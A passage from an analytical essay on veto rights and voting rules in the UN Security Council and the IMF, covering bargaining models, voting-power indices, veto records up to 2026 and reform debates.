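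Majority rule requires an outvoted state to accept a loss of 8. If it refuses, the action fails and cooperation ends permanently, so it compares the 8 it would save with the value of all future meetings. That value is δ/(1 − δ) times the value of a single meeting, which is 1.25. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a government values the next meeting relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, future meetings are worth 9 × 1.25 = 11.25, and the outvoted state complies. If δ is 0.8, they are worth only 5, and it refuses. Unanimity avoids this problem because no state has to act against its wishes.

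Maggi and Morelli show that, in a larger organisation, requiring a higher majority short of unanimity does not help. An outvoted member still loses 8 by complying, and the institution is worth less to it because fewer good proposals pass. The best rule is therefore either unanimity or the majority that would be ideal if decisions could be enforced. With equal members, the IMF's 85% threshold would be ideal only if opponents typically lost almost six times as much as supporters gained.

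Maggi and Morelli predict majority rule where governments are stable, meet often and usually want similar things, because cooperation is then worth more to them. Payments to outvoted members can also help sustain majority rule, but only to a limited extent, because governments may refuse to pay. If stakes vary, the best arrangement may be unanimity for sensitive matters and majority rule for technical ones, as in the European Union. The Security Council and the IMF also make their most sensitive decisions harder to pass, but neither gives every member a veto over them.

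All members in the model are identical, so it cannot directly explain why only some have a veto. In their closing pages, Maggi and Morelli suggest an extension that would explain this. A state that would do well if the organisation broke up is more tempted to defy a vote. They expect that in some conditions the best rule would give a veto only to such states, but they call this an initial intuition and do not prove it.

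The three-state example shows how this might work. Let δ be 0.95, so that all future meetings together are worth 19 times as much as one meeting now, and suppose one state could get 1 per meeting by itself. Under majority rule, defying a vote would save that state 8 but forfeit its gain from membership, which is only 0.25 per meeting, or 4.75 in all. A veto removes this incentive to defy and raises the gain from membership to 2.25 per meeting.

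The other two states' gains fall from 1.25 to 0.5 per meeting. They still comply, because their future gains are worth 19 × 0.5 = 9.5, more than the 8 they would save by refusing. But if δ were 0.9, those gains would be worth only 4.5 and they would refuse. A veto that secures the strong state's compliance can therefore lead the other states to stop complying.

### Unequal members

In *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, Caro-Burnett (2020) develops a similar model with unequal members. Again, nobody can enforce decisions, every member has to take part, and members cannot pay each other. The designers choose a voting rule that maximises the members' total welfare, and may count some members' welfare more than others'.

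If members are patient enough, the best rule is a weighted vote. Each state's weight is the sum of its gain from an action it favours and its loss from one it opposes, multiplied by the importance the designers give to its welfare. Suppose the designers treat three states equally. One gains 2 or loses 7, and each of the others gains 3 or loses 2. The weights are then 9, 5 and 5, and a proposal needs a total weight of 11 to pass, the sum of the three possible losses.

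This rule passes an action exactly when its total gains are at least as large as its total losses. The first state can block anything, because the other two have only 10 votes between them, but it needs the support of one of them to pass anything. It has a veto because it has more to lose than the others, although the designers did not favour it. The same reasoning would support a veto for any state that a decision could badly harm, including a small state facing intervention, so it does not by itself justify giving vetoes only to great powers.

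When members are less patient, fixed weights no longer secure compliance. The weights must then vary with circumstances, so that a state has more say when a decision would hurt it most. Caro-Burnett also lets members take an action partially, for example by imposing weaker sanctions. Partial action requires a smaller sacrifice from those who oppose it, so some arrangement always does better than unanimity. If states also differ in their outside options, the weights must be adjusted further for any member whose participation constraint is tight.

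Caro-Burnett models the United Nations by dividing its members into founders, whose welfare the designers care about, and others, whose welfare they ignore. Each founder has a veto if its loss from an unwelcome action would exceed the combined gains of all the other founders. With five founders who each gain 1 from an action they favour, each would have to lose more than 4 from one it opposed. The other members still need some influence, because the institution depends on their cooperation, which they would withhold if the founders always overruled them. For a range of discount factors, a council with permanent veto holders and rotating members can carry out the best rule.

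One version, with five founders, ten rotating members and a threshold of nine votes, matches the present Security Council exactly. However, other combinations satisfy the same condition. For example, if the best rule requires the support of four non-founders, the original Council of 1945, with six elected members and a threshold of seven, also fits. The model shows that such a council can be a sensible way to secure cooperation, but it does not explain these numbers.

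The model also explains why some countries might serve on the Council more often than others. One numerical example has a founder, two states that lose a great deal when others overrule them, and three that lose less. Each of the two states with more to lose has a seat about 76% of the time, and each of the other three about 49%. Caro-Burnett suggests that such differences could explain why Japan, India and Brazil serve so often. But in the model, members choose the council after learning what everyone wants on a single issue, so that its vote will produce the decision they have already identified as best. Real elected members serve for two years and vote on many issues that nobody foresaw.

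The model's largest assumption is that only the founders' welfare matters. Caro-Burnett justifies this by pointing out that the victors of the war designed the UN to protect their own power. That is reasonable as history, but the model therefore takes the founders' dominance for granted and does not test whether Britain, France or China would have joined without a veto.

Blomberg and Broz (2013), in *The Political Economy of IMF Voting Power and Quotas*, study a different concession, the link between votes and contributions at the IMF. They treat the Fund as an insurance scheme in which rich countries mostly pay and poor countries mostly borrow. If votes do not depend on contributions and the two groups have equal power, the rich contribute nothing. If larger contributions bring more votes, the rich contribute even when they have no more informal power than the poor. Margaret Thatcher expressed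 the creditors' view when she refused to put British deposits in a bank "totally run by those on overdraft".

This is a plausible reason to give creditors more votes, but part of the result comes from how the model adds up welfare. A larger contribution gives the rich countries' welfare more weight in the total that the model maximises. Because their incomes are higher, the extra weight raises the total even before anyone benefits from the insurance. Blomberg and Broz also find that countries with a larger share of world income had larger quotas in the reviews they studied, even after allowing for the Fund's own formulas, and that the effect was smaller under right-wing governments. These patterns fit their theory but do not show how much creditors would have paid with fewer votes.

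### When power shifts

These models explain little about what happens when the balance of power changes after an institution is founded. Maggi and Morelli assume that preferences in one period reveal nothing about preferences in the next, and Caro-Burnett assumes that each member's expected payoff stays constant over time. Caro-Burnett mentions an extension in which states that have made sacrifices would earn more influence later, but leaves it for future work. Voeten examines how a superpower uses an existing advantage but does not address how it might lose that advantage.

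Suppose that in the opening example the strong state received a full veto when its outside option was 3, and that this option later falls to 0. Membership without a veto, worth 1, would now be enough to keep it in. But if amending the rules requires its consent, it will keep a privilege worth 6 that the institution no longer needs to give it. Meanwhile, the outside option of a state that joined without a veto may rise from 0 to 3, giving that state reason to leave or to demand a veto.

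Maggi and Morelli predict that an organisation may move from unanimity to majority rule as it gains access to new members, but will never move back. In their model, members are identical and can choose a new rule at any time, so everybody benefits from the switch. But a state with a special veto would usually lose from giving it up. Governments moved from the League's unanimity rule to the UN's narrower veto only when they replaced the League with a new organisation.

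### Counting power on the Security Council

The bargaining models describe which rule members might choose. A separate body of mathematics measures how much influence a given rule gives each member, starting from the fact that a member's influence can differ greatly from its share of the votes.

Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The winning coalitions are 50 and 49, 50 and 1, and all three. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The largest member is critical in all three coalitions and the other two in one each, so 49 votes give no more influence than a single vote. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is each member's share of these critical positions, here 60%, 20% and 20%.

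A member can have votes but no influence. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1973. Every other member had an even number of votes and the threshold was 12, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

On the Security Council, a substantive resolution needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 1,024 possible groups of elected members, of which 176 have three members or fewer. That leaves 848 winning coalitions. Each permanent member is critical in all 848, while an elected member is critical only in the 84 where exactly three of the other nine elected members are also in favour.

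The total number of critical positions is therefore 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. Each permanent member's Banzhaf share is 848/5,080, or about 16.7%, and each elected member's is 84/5,080, or about 1.7%. By this measure, a permanent member has about ten times as much power as an elected one.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik devised in the 1950s, gives a much larger gap. It imagines the members joining a coalition one by one, in every possible order, and credits the member whose arrival makes it win. An elected member gets the credit only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected ones. The proportion of orders in which this happens is

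84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! ≈ 0.00186

where 8! means 8 × 7 × … × 1. Each elected member therefore has about 0.19% of the power. The ten together have about 1.9%, which leaves about 19.6% for each permanent member, more than a hundred times an elected member's share.

The indices differ because the Shapley–Shubik index gives all the credit to the member whose vote completes a winning coalition, and this is often the last permanent member, joining after enough elected members have already done so. Leech prefers the Banzhaf index, following the sociologist James Coleman. Coleman objected that the Shapley–Shubik approach treats a vote as a prize for the winners to divide, whereas a public decision has fixed consequences for everyone. His objection seems to apply to most of the Security Council's work, since members cannot divide a ceasefire or an arms embargo among themselves. The choice of index greatly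 affects how unequal the Council appears.

Both calculations treat each vote as yes or no, but a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. If two permanent members abstain and the other three vote in favour, the resolution needs votes from six elected members instead of four. The usual figures therefore somewhat understate the elected members' importance.

Neither index measures how hard it is for a body to pass a proposal. Coleman proposed three further measures, which Leech applies to the IMF. A body's power to act is the share of all possible coalitions that win. A member's power to block is the share of winning coalitions that would lose without that member, and its power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. The table applies these measures to a fifteen-member council that needs nine votes to pass a proposal, with different numbers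 of members holding a veto.

| Number of vetoes | Power to act | Veto holder's power to block | Veto holder's power to initiate | Other member's power to block | Other member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | – | – | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| One | 19.8% | 100% | 24.6% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| Three | 7.7% | 100% | 8.3% | 18.4% | 1.5% |
| Five | 2.6% | 100% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

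A state with the only veto would have more power both to block decisions and to get them passed than if no state had a veto. With five vetoes, each holder can still block everything, but its power to initiate is only a fifth of what it would be with no vetoes. A great power therefore benefits from its own veto but loses from the others'. Reducing the number of vetoes to three, which James considers the minimum, would triple the number of winning coalitions without weakening the remaining holders' power to block.

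These percentages measure only how difficult the voting rule makes it to pass a resolution. They do not predict how often resolutions pass, because they are calculated as if every coalition were equally likely, whereas in practice members negotiate a draft before voting on it.

### American power at the IMF

At the IMF, a member's voting power depends less on its share of the votes than on the majority a decision needs. Leech calculated Banzhaf indices for the Board of Governors, the Fund's highest body, in 1999. The United States had 17.55% of the votes, but 25.40% of the voting power on ordinary decisions and only 3.57% on decisions that needed an 85% majority. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, repeated the calculation with newer figures and found the same pattern.

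| Measure | United States | Japan | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.63% | 2.22% |
| Share of power with a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.43% | 2.05% |
| Share of power with an 85% threshold | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.73% | 2.59% |

On ordinary decisions, the United States has a larger share of the power than of the votes because the other votes are spread among 190 members. If those members vote independently, their votes usually divide fairly evenly, and the American block of 16.49% is often enough to decide the result. In Leech's figures for 1999, the American vote would decide the result in 76% of all possible divisions among the other members, and the Japanese vote in 17%.

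It may seem strange that the United States has the same share of power as Japan under the 85% rule, when only the United States can block such a decision alone. The explanation is that most coalitions that reach 85% only just do so. Such a coalition would usually fail if Japan left it, so Japan is critical almost as often as the United States. The Banzhaf index divides influence into shares but does not show how much influence there is to divide. For a veto, Coleman's measures are more informative. Leech calculated them for a range of thresholds:

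| Majority required | Fund's power to act | American power to block | American power to initiate | Japanese power to block | Japanese power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 55% | 36.1% | 92.0% | 52.0% | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| 60% | 21.9% | 98.3% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 11.6% |
| 65% | 10.1% | 99.8% | 11.2% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

Raising the voting threshold protects a large member because fewer coalitions can reach it without that member's votes. It also makes decisions harder to pass, because every other sizeable member can block more easily. At 65%, the United States could defeat almost any winning coalition by leaving it. Moving from 50% to 65% raises its power to block by 23 percentage points and lowers its power to initiate by 65 points. At 85%, it can veto any decision, but it needs the support of nearly all other members to change anything.

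John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation at Bretton Woods, objected to the American plan for a four-fifths majority. In a passage quoted by Leech, he argued that it would limit American power to obtain changes as much as it would increase American power to stop them. He also warned that small groups of countries could use the rule against the United States. Gold producers, for example, might stop it from raising the gold value of the dollar. The British preferred simple majorities for everything.

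Leech agrees with Keynes and recommends simple majorities for all decisions, arguing that the United States would gain influence by giving up its veto. That would be true for a government that wanted change as often as it wanted to prevent it. But a large creditor that is satisfied with the rules may lose more from a bad change than it gains from a good one, like the state in the opening example that loses 20 when outvoted and gains 10 when it gets its way. Such a state could reasonably prefer to have a veto even though it makes the institution less effective.

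Changing the threshold can also adjust power without renegotiating quotas. Petróczy tested thresholds from 50% to 87% and found that members' power comes closest to their share of the votes at 58% or 60%, depending on how one measures the difference. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power. The drawback is that only 26% of coalitions would win, compared with about half under a simple majority.

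Changes to voting weights and thresholds can affect voting power in unexpected ways. Petróczy describes research by Dreyer and Schotter, who found that an amendment to the IMF's articles in the 1970s reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but increased their voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index. A government that bargains only over its percentage of the votes may therefore misjudge how much power it has gained.

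The balance of power is slightly different on the Fund's executive board, where most of the 24 directors represent groups of countries. In 1999 the United States had 22.27% of the power over ordinary decisions on the board, less than it had among the governors. Some middle-sized countries gain from leading a group. The Dutch director, for example, cast 4.97% of the votes, although the Netherlands had only 2.45%. Even so, Leech and Leech (2003) find that weighted voting at the IMF and the World Bank tends to increase American power at the expense of all other members.

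### What the indices ignore

All these indices leave out what states want. They treat a coalition of the United States and Iran as being as likely as one of the United States and Britain. The American and Soviet vetoes of 1945 had the same Banzhaf value, but the Soviet Union needed its veto much more because it had fewer friends on the Council. An index also cannot show whether a privilege was large enough to meet a participation constraint, because that depends on what a state gains or loses from the decisions as well as on how often its vote could change them.

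The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made a similar criticism of research on the European Union, arguing that the indices show nothing about how it actually makes decisions. Leech replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. A constitution has to last through changes in governments and alliances, so it is useful to know how much power the rules give each member before considering its allies. This reply is convincing for a designer who cannot foresee the members' preferences, but weaker for the founders of 1945, who had a good idea of who would oppose whom.

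Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues, whose work Petróczy summarises, tried to build preferences into the indices by giving more weight to coalitions of countries with close political, economic or regional ties. In their results for the IMF's executive board, the group of countries led by the Netherlands has more power than the United States when a decision needs 85% of the votes, although only the United States can block such a decision by itself.

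## How the privileges have been used

The five permanent members of the Security Council score equally on voting-power indices but have used their vetoes very differently. By Security Council Report's count, they cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions between the founding of the UN and the end of 2025. There are more vetoes than drafts because several members can veto the same draft. Britain, France and the United States, for example, cast 30 vetoes by jointly blocking ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

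Three more drafts were vetoed in 2026, bringing the total to at least 325 vetoes on 267 drafts by early December. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a table that the procedural experts Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws maintain, includes one joint veto by China and Russia that was not in the 2025 edition. China and Russia also vetoed a draft on Iran in September, and Russia alone vetoed one on Western Sahara in October.

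| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | Vetoes to early December 2026 | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | 158 | Applications for UN membership, later Syria |
| United States | 94 | 94 | Israel |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 | Southern Africa |
| China | 21 | 23 | Syria, always with Russia |
| France | 18 | 18 | Southern Africa |
| Not officially attributed | 2 | 2 | Choice of Secretary-General, in private meetings |
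| Total | 320 | 325 | |

### Who vetoed what, and when

Until 1965 the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did. Many of the Soviet vetoes kept new members out of the UN, because Moscow feared adding to the pro-Western majority in the General Assembly. Sievers and Daws count 51 vetoes of membership applications, about a third of all the vetoes Moscow has ever cast. Security Council Report counts 37. On either count, the Soviet Union made heavy use of the veto for a purpose unrelated to military action. Most of the applicants eventually joined, sixteen of them through a package deal in December 1955.

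The United States cast no vetoes before 1970, more because most of the Council agreed with it than out of restraint. Decolonisation then brought dozens of new members with different priorities into the UN. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other state, most often to block drafts that it thought would harm Israel.

Britain and France mostly used their vetoes to protect colonial and commercial interests. At least 17 of Britain's 30 vetoes and 10 of France's 18 concerned southern Africa. Neither has cast a veto since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution condemning the US invasion of Panama.

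Vetoes blocked ten draft resolutions in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. Security Council Report attributes this to American predominance and unusually good relations among the five permanent members. The rate rose from 1.2 blocked drafts a year between 1990 and 2014 (30 in total) to 3.7 a year between 2015 and 2024 (37 in total). Fourteen of those 37 drafts were about the civil war in Syria. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986.

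Some of this rise may reflect a change in which disagreements reach a public vote. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, observe less willingness now to hide the Council's divisions from the public. A sponsor who expects a veto can withdraw the draft or force a vote to embarrass the blocking state. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often result from a "desire to portray the opponent in a negative light". This explanation was self-serving but probably fits some cases.

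### Vetoes that nobody cast

The count of vetoes leaves out drafts that sponsors dropped or weakened because they expected a veto. Diplomats call this the pocket veto. It is hard to document because the UN keeps a written record of a draft only if someone formally circulates it, and sponsors seldom circulate a draft without a reasonable chance of success. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

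*Beyond the Veto* (Gifkins 2021) finds that veto threats seldom stop a resolution outright. One exception came before the Iraq war in 2003, when France and Russia threatened to veto a resolution authorising force and its sponsors never put it to a vote. France had not cast a veto for thirteen years, so a veto can remain useful to its holder even after long disuse.

More often, the threat of a veto changes a resolution's text. In 2019 the United States threatened to veto a resolution on women, peace and security until the drafters removed provisions on reproductive health care for survivors of sexual violence, although earlier resolutions had included such provisions. When the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court, the United States obtained an exemption for nationals of countries other than Sudan that had not joined the court. Both resolutions passed, so neither threat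 appears in the veto statistics.

The permanent members also influence what the Council discusses. Adding an agenda item is a procedural matter that no state can veto, but the Council rarely adds one against a permanent member's wishes. In late 2003 and early 2004, the United States and Britain resisted discussing Darfur because they did not want to endanger separate peace talks between Sudan's government and the south. In 2019 the United States, Britain and France also led the drafting on 30 of the 39 agenda items that had an assigned drafter, while China led on none. China holds the same veto as the other three, so the veto alone cannot explain why those three led so much of the drafting.

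The choice of a Secretary-General shows hidden vetoes most clearly. A candidate needs nine votes in the Council and no veto before the General Assembly can appoint them. The Council begins with secret straw polls, in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds the permanent members use red ballots, and a single red "discourage" usually ends a candidacy, as the Lowy Institute's *Asking "who will be the next UN Secretary-General" is the wrong question* explains.

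Ten polls had failed to produce a successor to António Guterres by 30 November 2026, a month before the end of his term. In the tenth, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received 11 "encourage" votes, two more than she needed, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and one permanent member against. Rafael Grossi of Argentina had seven in favour and three permanent members against.

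Observers believe the United States and Russia were the two that opposed Grynspan, the Lowy Institute reports, but the ballots are secret, so neither has to defend its choice. None of these objections will be counted as vetoes unless someone forces a formal vote. The same was true in 1981, when China stopped Kurt Waldheim from winning a third term by opposing him in sixteen successive ballots.

### Western Sahara, October 2026

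A veto usually preserves the status quo, but it can also end an arrangement that needs regular renewal. Since 1991, the UN mission in Western Sahara had monitored a ceasefire between Morocco, which controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, which seeks independence. The mission was also meant to help organise a referendum on the territory's future, but the vote never took place because the two sides could not agree on who was eligible.

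In October 2025 the Council renewed the peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara for a year and adopted Morocco's plan for autonomy as the basis for negotiations. Russia abstained. A year later the United States proposed closing the mission on 30 April 2027 and setting up a political mission that would no longer prepare for a referendum, according to *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026). The draft described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as "the only feasible solution". On 30 October it won eleven votes, but Russia vetoed it. Russia objected that the text prejudged the outcome of the negotiations, according to *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston's commentary for the United Nations University.

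Russia's own draft would have renewed the existing mandate for a year. Three members voted for it, the United States voted against it and eleven abstained, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The American vote did not count as a veto, because the draft was already six votes short of the number needed to pass. The mandate expired the next day.

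Russia's veto was the immediate cause of the mission's end, but the peacekeepers would have left six months later anyway under the American draft. If six of the abstaining members had backed the Russian draft, the United States could have vetoed it. Each power preferred no mission to the other's version, but only Russia's veto appears in the statistics.

The UN lost its means of monitoring and calming a front line where the ceasefire had broken down in 2020, and little of the resulting harm fell on either power. In Russia's view, the benefit was that the Council did not endorse one party's claim to the territory.

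### Iran, September 2026

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed a permanent member to use its veto to restore sanctions rather than block them. The Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any party to the agreement could complain that Iran was seriously in breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with their own vetoes. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

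The panel of experts that monitored the revived sanctions still needed renewal by 26 September 2026. On 17 September, an American draft to extend it received eleven votes in favour and two abstentions, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia also objected to holding the meeting, arguing that the Council had no legal basis for discussing the matter because the resolution behind the nuclear agreement had expired in October 2025.

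*UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that China, speaking in the General Assembly, blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the agreement and on two rounds of American strikes during negotiations. The vetoes did not lift the sanctions, which would take a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. Western governments can therefore keep the sanctions formally in force, while Russia and China can stop the UN from monitoring compliance. Russia used its veto in the same way in 2024 to end the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

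In both 2026 cases, the effect of a veto depended largely on what would happen if the Council did nothing. The Western Sahara mission and the Iran panel would end unless renewed, so one permanent member could end them by vetoing renewal. The sanctions on Iran have no end date, which lets one permanent member keep them in place by vetoing their removal. Founders can therefore change how much power a veto gives, without changing the voting rule, by choosing whether decisions expire.

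### American interests and lending

The United States cannot block an ordinary IMF loan by its own votes, so any strong American influence over lending must come partly from other sources. Several statistical studies have looked for such influence. In *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999), Strom Thacker examined 87 developing countries between 1985 and 1994. He measured their closeness to the United States by their votes in the UN General Assembly on issues the State Department had called important. Governments that moved towards the American position were more likely to receive a loan, even after he allowed for their economic circumstances. The results for governments' initial closeness were less consistent.

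This pattern suggests that the Fund rewarded countries for changing sides, but it could also arise without any American pressure on the Fund if new governments changed their foreign policy and sought IMF programmes at the same time.

Randall Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) looked at enforcement instead. It used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study how long the Fund withheld money after a government broke its loan conditions. Countries with closer ties to the United States, France or Britain faced shorter suspensions. This was true of France and Britain even though neither had much more than 5% of the votes.

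Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland used the timing of countries' terms on the Security Council to make other explanations for favorable treatment by the International Monetary Fund less likely. Elected members cannot serve consecutive terms, and some regions rotate their seats, so the timing of a country's term has little to do with its need for a loan. If the Fund treats a country better during its term, the country's vote on the Council is a likely reason.

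*Global Horse Trading* (2009) covered 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that elected members of the UN Security Council were more likely to take part in IMF programmes. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same economists, examined 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members received about 30% fewer conditions. The economists also studied World Bank lending to 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that Council members received more projects, but not larger loans.

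The effect on American aid is larger. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, 2006) compared each country's aid before, during and after its time on the Council, using data from 1946 to 2001. American aid rose by 59% while a country held a seat, or about $16 million a year for the average developing country. In years when the Council was prominent in the *New York Times*, the increase was about $45 million. Aid rose around the time of a country's election and fell again when its term ended, so a general improvement in relations with Washington is unlikely to explain the increase.

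Countries that voted against the United States could lose aid. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the United States cut off about $70 million.

### Formal votes and informal influence

Some of these findings support the view that informal influence matters more than formal votes. Kuziemko and Werker found that aid from UN agencies also rose, by 8%, and that most of this increase seemed to come from UNICEF, the children's fund. The United States has neither a veto nor extra votes at UNICEF, but it is a major donor, and every executive director in the period was American. In *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (2010), Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found that developing countries with a seat on the Bank's executive board received roughly twice as much from its main lending arm. They thought boardroom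 customs were a more likely cause than the votes.

The payments to Council members suggest the opposite. The United States can block any resolution alone, but it needs nine votes to pass one, and it would have little reason to pay for votes that did not matter. Here it uses informal means to win formal votes. At the IMF, informal influence may also rest on formal power. Staff who want a quota increase know that it cannot pass without American consent, so they have reason to accommodate the United States on other matters. The lending studies do not separate this from the effects of American money, alliances or the Fund's location in Washington.

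In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone argues that the formal rules govern ordinary business and give weaker members a real say, but the strongest state can informally override those rules when its vital interests are at stake. He argues that other members tolerate this as long as it happens rarely. In February 1995, for example, the IMF approved a $17.8 billion loan to Mexico under heavy pressure from the US Treasury, and several European governments abstained in protest at how little time they had been given.

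If Stone is right, a state that expects to have informal influence needs fewer formal privileges to make joining worthwhile. The United States, unlike the Soviet Union, was in that position in 1945 because it had money and allies and hosted both financial institutions. Informal influence also harms the institution, because borrowers with powerful allies learn that the conditions on their loans are negotiable.

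### Obstruction or protection

Critics of the veto argue from its record that it blocks the action the UN exists to take. Defenders read the same record as evidence that the veto keeps rival powers inside the organisation and prevents a majority from turning the UN against a state with nuclear weapons.

What the vetoes blocked mostly supports the critics' view. If protection were the main purpose, vetoes should mainly concern sanctions or force against a permanent member, or disputes that might lead to war between great powers. Sixty vetoes blocked membership applications. In 2022 and 2023 Russia vetoed extensions of a scheme for delivering aid across Syria's borders, although the scheme posed no military threat to Russia. The Western Sahara mission and the Iran panel posed no military threat either, although Russia and China could see the panel as helping a rival put pressure on a partner.

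Defenders can reply that the veto matters most when it deters members from making proposals at all. The Council has never voted on binding sanctions against Russia over Ukraine. In February 2022, eleven members supported a draft deploring the invasion, and without the veto the same majority might have gone on to impose sanctions that every UN member would have had to apply. Critics would call the lack of sanctions a missed chance to restrain an aggressor, while defenders would say that imposing them would have been the kind of confrontation the founders wanted to avoid.

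The Korean War came closest to a test of what would happen without the veto. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate began boycotting the Council because the government in Taipei still held China's seat. With no Soviet veto to stop it, the Council recommended that members help South Korea, and an American-led force fought under the UN flag against North Korea, a Soviet ally. The Soviet delegate returned in August and resumed vetoing. The episode shows that the Council could act quickly without a veto and that it could be used against one side in the Cold War. It does not show whether the Soviet Union would have stayed in the UN if it had lost the veto permanently, because it could still return to the Council and use its veto.

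Better evidence would come from what happens after a resolution passes. If critics are right, the Council would act more often in conflicts where no permanent member has a stake, and its resolutions would change what the fighters do. If governments and armed groups ignore most resolutions, removing the veto would achieve less than critics hope. Testing the defenders' argument requires archives. If defenders are right, the records should show that officials in Moscow, Washington or Beijing seriously considered leaving the UN when they expected to lose a vote they could not block, and that other governments abandoned plans for UN sanctions or force because of the veto. If those governments abandoned their plans because they feared nuclear war, the veto was not needed to stop them.

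Powerful states have left organisations that gave them no veto, which offers some support to the veto's defenders. Russia announced in March 2022 that it was leaving the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, one day before the other members expelled it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and again in 2018. But a great power loses far less by leaving either body than it would by leaving the UN.

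Almost no state has left the UN, with or without a veto. All five permanent members are still in it after eight decades, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons but no veto, have also stayed. Indonesia is the only member to have withdrawn, in January 1965, and it returned the following year. The permanent members' continued membership therefore cannot show what the veto contributed, although defenders often treat it as proof that the veto works.

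Membership also constrains the permanent members less than the defenders' argument implies. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Council's authorisation, Russia invaded Ukraine, and both kept their seats. A seat brings recognition, a platform and influence over other states' disputes, and much of that would remain if the veto covered only enforcement. The most direct test of whether any of the five would leave without the full veto would be to narrow it, but each of them can block that change.

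## Attempts to change or restrain the privileges

Governments have enlarged the Security Council once, without changing the veto. The UN had 51 members when it began and 113 by the end of 1963, many of them former colonies that wanted Council seats. That December the General Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to raise the number of elected members from six to ten. Of the permanent members, only the Chinese government in Taipei voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five ratified the amendment, and it took effect on 31 August 1965.

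Any of the five permanent members could have stopped the enlargement by not ratifying the amendment. But blocking it would have offended dozens of new states whose support the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted, and the amendment took away little that the permanent members valued. Permanent members can therefore drop their opposition to a reform when blocking it would lose them support and the reform leaves their veto intact.

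India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, however, argued in October 2026 that the Security Council's 1965 enlargement strengthened the permanent members, because the ratio of permanent to elected seats went from 5:6 to 5:10, according to Press Trust of India's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026). The voting-power indices give his claim mixed support. On the Shapley–Shubik index, a permanent member had about 91 times the power of an elected one before 1965 and has about 105 times as much now. But the elected members' combined share of power rose from 1.3% to 1.9% on that index and from 9.5% to 16.5% on the Banzhaf index.

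China's veto passed from Taipei to Beijing after the General Assembly voted on 25 October 1971, by 76 to 35 with 17 abstentions, to recognise the Beijing government as China's representative and expel Taipei's. Because the vote decided who represented an existing member, it needed no Charter amendment and Taipei could not veto it. Article 23 still lists the "Republic of China". Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991 after a letter from Boris Yeltsin, without a vote. A privilege granted to a named state can thus survive a revolution or the state's break-up, but it has never passed to a different country because that country grew stronger.

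### Negotiations on new permanent members

Since 2009 governments have discussed enlarging the Council again in a General Assembly forum called the Intergovernmental Negotiations. After 17 rounds they still have no draft to negotiate over, Harish complained in a debate reported in IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). He blamed Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy and including Pakistan, which has used procedural manoeuvres to stop the forum from adopting a text. The Assembly's 2008 decision to hold the talks asked for "the widest possible political acceptance". Harish argued that this does not mean consensus, and that requiring consensus gives every opponent a veto.

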